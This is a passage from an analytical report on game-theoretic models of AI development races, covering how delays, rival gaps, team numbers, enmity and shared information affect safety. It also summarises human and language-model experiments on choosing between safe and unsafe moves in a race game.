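An early unsafe move is less risky in a longer race because risk depends on the share of rounds played unsafely. In an 18-round race, one unsafe move carries a risk of 5 percent instead of 10, and the expected payoff rises to about 113 units, compared with 68 for always playing safe. If every unsafe move added a fixed amount of risk, extra rounds would not reduce it.

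Extra rounds also give a trailing player more chance to recover. After the fifth round, the race lasts four more rounds on average, so a player who always plays unsafe against a safe rival can expect to gain two steps. If the race lasted nine rounds longer, the expected gain would be 6.5 steps. A player three steps behind, who could expect to lose the shorter race even by always playing unsafe, would then have a reason to take risks. A halt would change neither the gap nor the number of rounds left.

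If players copy each other's last move, a halt could still matter, depending on what they do during it. Two such players who both start unsafe will stay unsafe for the rest of the race. If a regulator required both to play safe for one round, each would copy the other's safe move and continue safely. Simply stopping the race would not do this, because the last move each had seen would still be unsafe. The safe round would also have no lasting effect on players who always play unsafe.

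The size of these effects in practice is doubtful, because people responded only weakly to the game's payoffs. According to a reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse*, the model with strong imitation of successful strategies predicts unsafe play about 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three risk levels. People actually played unsafely 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. To match these rates, Domingos and Han had to make imitation so weak that a company would copy another that earned 10 units more only 52.5 percent of the time. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent didn't change behaviour, so moving a threshold from 0.921 to 0.874 probably wouldn't either.

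### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*, with Domingos and Han among its authors, reported how seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the game. Each model produced 60 sequences of play against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for its Claude Opus 5. The human average was 56 percent.

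GPT-5.4-nano came closest to that average at 54 percent, but it didn't play like the human participants. A rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice, but a poor predictor of this model's. People also differed from one another much more than most models differed across repeated runs.

The researchers separately tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. These results don't carry over directly to the seven other models, but they show why a sensible-looking series of moves is poor evidence of strategic reasoning.

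Wording strongly affected the models' choices. The researchers told some models that their company's executive was cautious or fond of risk, without changing the game. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A test of an equal delay with language models would therefore have to describe the delay in several ways, since a word such as "emergency" might change the models' choices more than the delay itself.

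The study also ran races with three to five players. Without a description of its executive, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was first or tied for first. This resembles a fear of falling behind, but the pattern reversed with the more risk-loving descriptions. The researchers suspect the same problem as in the human data, that frequent unsafe play puts a player in the lead.

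### What the experiments leave untested

Neither of these experiments delayed all the players at once. Domingos and Han suggest studying a coordinated slowdown in future work, partly to find out whether it could stop players from answering one unsafe move with another. Their experiment used only one rule for the length of the race, so it provides no comparison between short and long races.

Older research covers parts of the problem. Domingos and Han report that people in tournament experiments often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes more of the reward. They also cite Daniel Zizzo's patent-race experiment, published in 2002, in which participants raced repeatedly under uncertainty about the technology. But they find that earlier studies rarely let a risky choice both speed up a player's progress and add to that player's own danger over many rounds.

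Experimenters could test the effect of a shared delay directly by interrupting some races halfway through, telling both players that neither can move for a while, and comparing their later choices with those in uninterrupted races. They could give other groups extra rounds or a compulsory safe round instead. The models predict different effects for these events, although an outside observer might see them all as the same delay.

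Even a clear result would be hard to apply to AI companies. The participants spent about 20 minutes on the whole experiment, for a bonus of at most £5. Each decided alone, while a company's decision involves managers, investors and safety staff who may disagree. The participants also knew each other's exact progress and the formula for the risk, both of which AI developers have to estimate.

The experiment also left out harm to others. In a race that could end in a shared catastrophe, falling behind would not protect anyone, so the conditional strategy that does best at a 90 percent maximum risk would be much less attractive.

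## Changes that do alter safety: gaps, team numbers, enmity and information

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an equal loss of capability doesn't change precautions as long as the gap between the top two teams, the number of teams, their enmity, and what they know about capabilities all stay the same. A real event could easily change one of these. A power shortage that delayed every lab by three months might also bankrupt one of them, and a government halt might bring in inspectors who reveal to each lab how close the others are. Safety levels could then change a great deal because of the bankruptcy or the new information, rather than the lost time.

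The models predict how each change would affect safety, but they don't cover how a shock would cause the change or how an outsider would notice it. The causes and signs suggested here are therefore reasoned guesses that nobody has tested on a real delay.

### A wider or narrower gap

When every team knows every team's capability and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its gap over the runner-up. If the gap halves from 0.3 to 0.15, the leader's safety level also halves, and the disaster probability rises from 70 to 85 percent. A leader whose gap is at least as large as its enmity takes full precautions, so at an enmity of 0.5, a fall in the gap from 1.2 to 0.6 would not affect safety.

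A delay that stopped new research but not imitation could halve the gap between the leader and a follower. At the copying rate in Gan's two-country model, this would take a little over six months. Chip shortages and research halts can also change the gap in months, even if every lab obeys the same rules.

The danger rises even if the leader doesn't notice the follower catching up. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. The follower then secretly reaches 0.65. The leader keeps its safety level, which gives it a score of 0.5, and the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.15. The disaster probability is about 85 percent, the same as if the leader had noticed, but the follower now launches the system.

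The gap matters much less when luck plays a large part. In Gan's model of a contest between two labs, with a sensitivity of 0.075 a month, shrinking a lead from 12 months to 6 only raises the gain in the chance of winning from hurrying by one month from 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. Evidence from human players is also weak, since the link between race position and unsafe choices in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* came from an exploratory analysis.

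An observer could estimate the gap between two labs by comparing the dates they reach the same score on an outside test. Public releases might mislead, because labs can hold systems back, as they do in the version of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* where Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag. Testers with access to unreleased systems would get a better measure. If the leader also shortened its safety tests whenever a rival caught up, it would be behaving as the model predicts.

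### Fewer or more teams

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and both enmity and μ are 1, going from five teams to three lowers the disaster probability from 0.80 to 0.67. Each remaining team is more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a dangerous victory. When every team knows every team's capability, the same change lowers the probability from 0.83 to 0.75. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge.

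As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 4, the disaster probability is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only teams with low capability take risks, and these teams are less likely to win when they have more rivals.

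Their explanation leaves out part of the effect. With two teams, a team takes full precautions once its capability reaches 1.5, but with five it needs a capability of 3. The winner is therefore more likely to take some risk in the larger race, although the risk it takes is smaller on average. The following figures, calculated from the model's formulas, separate the two effects:

| Teams | Chance that the winner takes some risk | Average risk when it does | Disaster probability |
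|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 33% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 24% | 17% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 45% | 14% | 6.4% |

Extra teams help only up to a point, and a race with six teams is more dangerous than one with two. The benefit also depends on secrecy. If all capabilities became public, the probability of disaster would be 12 percent with two teams and 27 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore think that dividing a team would be useful only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow did not remember each other's capabilities.

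Gan's model of competing labs also becomes more dangerous as labs are added:

| Labs | Compute used for capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

An extra lab gives each of the others one more rival to take the prize from. Each lab also causes a smaller share of the total hazard, so it takes less of the danger into account when it decides how fast to go. In these figures, the total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs.

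If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, a fourth lab no longer makes the others hurry. By Gan's formula, a lab accepts another month of delay if that month reduces the hazard by at least 7.5 percentage points with two labs, 8.3 with three and 8.0 with four. But the fourth lab still adds its own hazard, and Gan finds that the total risk rises steadily as the number of labs grows from one to five.

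In Gan's comparison, every lab keeps its own computing power, so a race with fewer labs also has fewer chips. That would fit a lab closing and leaving its data centres idle. A merger is closer to the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), where firms divide a fixed pool of resources and each splits its share between speed and safety. In that model too, more firms mean more speed in total and a greater risk of catastrophe once someone achieves AGI.

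Their model has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above it, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway because a rival's catastrophe would harm them too. The effect on risk of giving every firm more resources also reverses at this number. Extra resources may improve safety when there are few developers, because each can then spend more on safety as well as speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

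By the same reasoning, a shortage that took resources from every firm would slow the race. It could also make the race riskier if few firms were competing when the shortage began, or safer if many were.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. The players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but additional players make the competition less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the model with the opposite result, so the disagreement comes from the assumptions about how firms compete. In the earlier model, the most reckless player alone determines which activity levels can be equilibria, so the effect of a shock depends more on which player it removes than on how many remain.

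A delay could reduce the number of teams if some ran out of money while still paying for staff and data centres. It could also increase the number, for example if researchers left halted labs and founded new ones, or if companies not covered by the halt had time to catch up.

To notice such a change, an observer should count the organisations that could still train a leading system, since a company may keep its name after abandoning the race. A lab that stays in the race but develops very little can still affect the others. In Gan's three-lab model, when one lab slows almost to a stop, its rivals reduce the share of their computing power they use for research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. The observer should also find out who gets the chips and staff of any lab that closes.

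### How bad it is to lose

With five teams, no information and μ at 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the disaster probability from 0.80 to 0.60. A team that minds losing less has less reason to give up safety for a better chance of winning.

In this information case, the disaster probability depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so a shock can change both and leave the probability the same. If two of five teams closed but enmity among the rest rose from 0.6 to 1, the product would still be 3 and the probability would still be 0.67, although the closures alone would have lowered it.

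A shared emergency might reduce enmity if rivals helped each other recover, or increase it if one country blamed another for the emergency. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging their projects. They leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

Teams could also reduce the effect of enmity by sharing the prize, even if they continued to dislike each other. Bova and colleagues study a *windfall clause*, a promise by developers to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. If the winner donates a share τ of its prize, and the firms consider a donation *w* times as bad as a disaster, the clause multiplies their enmity by

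(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*).

If the winner donates half the prize and *w* is 0.4, an enmity of 1 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.625 (0.5/0.8), and the disaster probability with five teams falls from 0.80 to 0.68.

A larger pledge can benefit the firms themselves. With two firms that know each other's capabilities, and enmity and μ both at 1, each expects a payoff of about 0.17 without a clause. If the winner donated everything, neither firm would care who won, so neither would give up any safety to get ahead. Each would then expect a payoff of 1 − *w*, or 0.6 if *w* is 0.4. (These examples are calculations from Bova and colleagues' formulas.)

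A delay could give firms time to negotiate such a clause. Bova and colleagues suggest that it take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up profits alone. They find that firms have the strongest reason to join when the race is most dangerous, and usually still want to join after learning each other's capabilities. Enforcing the clause would be harder, since a winner with enormous profits might have the power to obstruct the courts.

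The size of the prize has a similar effect in Gan's model. Reducing it from three times the value of a lab's ordinary business to equal that value slows the labs about as much as halving the importance of an early finish, and the probability of catastrophe again falls to 49 percent. Raising the prize to nine times the value of the ordinary business pushes research to its maximum of 95 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 81 percent.

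Actions that require a sacrifice would be better evidence of a change in enmity than friendly statements. A binding agreement to share profits or a joint project would suggest that losing had become less bad for the teams. New sanctions, or a country's refusal to let its researchers work with a rival's, would suggest the opposite.

### What the teams know about capabilities

With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 1, the disaster probability is 0 if no team knows any capability, 0.56 if each knows its own, and 0.42 if every capability is public. The following table compares this race with two others:

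| What the teams know | *e* = 1, μ = 1 | *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | *e* = 0.5, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Their own capability | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Both capabilities | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

All three races are safest when teams don't know their own capability. A team without this information chooses precautions that suit its average chance of winning. A team that learns it is weak takes more risk, because its chance of winning is smaller and it has less to lose. When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival also takes more risk.

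If each team already knows its own capability, making all capabilities public can raise or lower safety. In the race with *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, a team that knows only its own capability never chooses a safety level above 0.67, even if its capability is the highest possible, because a rival might be just behind. If capabilities are public, a leader that is at least 0.5 ahead takes full precautions. When μ is 4, strong teams already take full precautions without knowing their rivals' capabilities, so publication mainly lowers safety, by revealing when a race is close.

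The harm remains when luck can decide who wins. With Emery-Xu and his co-authors' formula for the chance of winning, a decisiveness of 6, and *e* and μ both at 1, the disaster probability is about 35 percent if two teams know nothing and 57 percent if they know both capabilities. (These figures come from solving for the equilibrium with only the winner able to cause a disaster.)

But information also corrects mistakes, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note. In the earlier example, where two teams each think an equal delay hit them alone, publishing both capabilities would lower the probability of disaster from about 77 percent back to 67 percent. Information that would be useless or harmful to teams with accurate beliefs could therefore help after a confusing shock.

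A halt could reveal labs' capabilities if inspectors published test results, while an outage could hide them if labs stopped releasing systems. An observer could check whether official reports show how advanced each lab is or only whether it complied. An observer could also watch for a lab changing its safety plans soon after learning something about a rival.

Publishing research findings has a different effect from publishing a ranking. In Gan's ideal form of open source, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead of the others. Each lab's work also advances the others equally, so the lab takes account of all the hazard it adds. Labs then slow to the pace they would choose together. They use 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 6 percent instead of 75 percent.

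Real publication would fall short of this, because a lab that delayed publishing its findings would keep a head start until it did, and the findings could reach foreign competitors that did not publish theirs. An event that only let outsiders monitor how labs used their chips would not have the same effect, because it wouldn't give rivals access to anyone's findings.

Gan makes a similar point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit speed or require companies to publish the audit results. In the model, if the audits led every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, labs would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall to 4 percent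 if a common rule also set the labs' speed.

### When firms can see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that develop at the same speed and each decide when to stop for good. In this model, the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and information helps them to stop.

In the earlier example with a limit of 3.5 units of technology, a firm that is at the limit and sees its rival stop will stop too, because more profit is no longer worth the danger. Each firm can therefore stop there without fearing that the other will carry on. In every equilibrium, at least one firm reaches about 1.9 units, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything.

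These are levels of technology, not dates, so a common freeze moves neither of them by itself.

However, safety research during the freeze could move the limit. In the same example, if the research halved the hazard at every level, the limit would rise from 3.5 units to 5.2. If both firms were at 2 units when the freeze began and later continued to the limit, the chance of a disaster after the freeze would be 76 percent, compared with 59 percent without the research. The chance would be higher because the firms would still stop at the same hazard per unit, but would develop much further before reaching it.

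The result could also reverse if existing systems remained dangerous after development stopped. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh find, firms stop when the growth of their profit falls below

λ′/(*r* + λ),

where λ is the hazard, λ′ is how fast it grows with technology, and *r* is the discount rate. With *r* at 0.1, λ at 0.2 and λ′ at 0.1, this is 0.33. If an accident during the delay added a permanent 0.3 to the hazard at every level, it would fall to 0.17, and the firms would develop further. They would already be so likely to lose everything that a little more danger would matter less to them.

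Slow monitoring can remove the limit. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which racing brings a disaster after one unit of time on average. Both firms would be much better off if they stopped together, but a firm that stops alone loses ground until its rival notices. If noticing takes more than 15 units on average, racing forever is an equilibrium, in which a disaster is certain. With faster monitoring, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

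Fifteen units is a long time here, since the race usually ends in disaster after one unit. In this example, firms that are sure of each other's rationality need very little monitoring, because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

### When firms doubt that a rival would stop

Distrust causes more trouble. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be irrational and never stop. Suppose that it takes two units of time on average to notice that a rival has stopped. The following results, calculated from their formulas, show how the outcome depends on each firm's belief about the other:

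| Chance that a rival is rational | Equilibrium outcomes |
|---|---|
| 5% | Both firms race forever |
| 15% | Rational firms may stop immediately or race forever |
| 50% | Two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4% |

Faster monitoring can make matters worse at first. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance its rival is rational. If noticing a stop takes three units of time, the firms can agree to stop immediately and keep to the agreement. If it takes only one, each firm would rather race until it sees that the other has stopped, because it loses little by waiting for proof. Both firms reason this way, so neither stops.

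If noticing that a rival has stopped takes half a unit of time, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will follow quickly. At this level of trust, however, two rational firms could still race forever with a probability of up to 90 percent, and even instant monitoring would lower that maximum only to 30 percent.

If inspectors stayed in the labs after an outside halt ended, firms would notice sooner when a rival stopped again. The halt would be weak evidence that a rival could be trusted, because even a firm that would never stop willingly has to stop when the government switches off its data centres. A lab that stayed paused after the order ended, while losing customers to its competitors, would give much better evidence that it could be trusted.

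An observer could measure transparency by how long outsiders take to confirm that a lab has slowed down. Trust is harder to measure, but one sign would be labs agreeing to stop on a fixed date without first demanding proof that their rivals had stopped.

These predictions depend on firms never restarting once they stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could restart, threats to do so could keep a race going beyond the limit or persuade firms to stop well before it. Firms can restart after a temporary government halt, so such a halt may produce outcomes that the original model excludes.

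### Why information harms one race and helps another

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their precautions only once, so a leader that discovers a close rival can protect its position only by cutting safety. If it took more care, the rival would not respond by doing the same and might win.

In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn whether their rival has stopped while they can still change their own plans, so one firm's restraint can lead to the other's. Fudenberg and Koh point out that this coordination can't arise in the earlier model, where everyone chooses at the same time. The two results are compatible because they concern different information at different points in a race.

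An inspection after a common shock could provide both kinds of information. Two labs could cut their precautions if it showed they were level, but evidence that both had stopped could reassure them enough not to restart.

The timing of an inspection could also matter. In the model of states racing to deploy AGI, Tan finds that verifying each side's research slows the race during development but makes it less stable in the final stage, when one side could break away.
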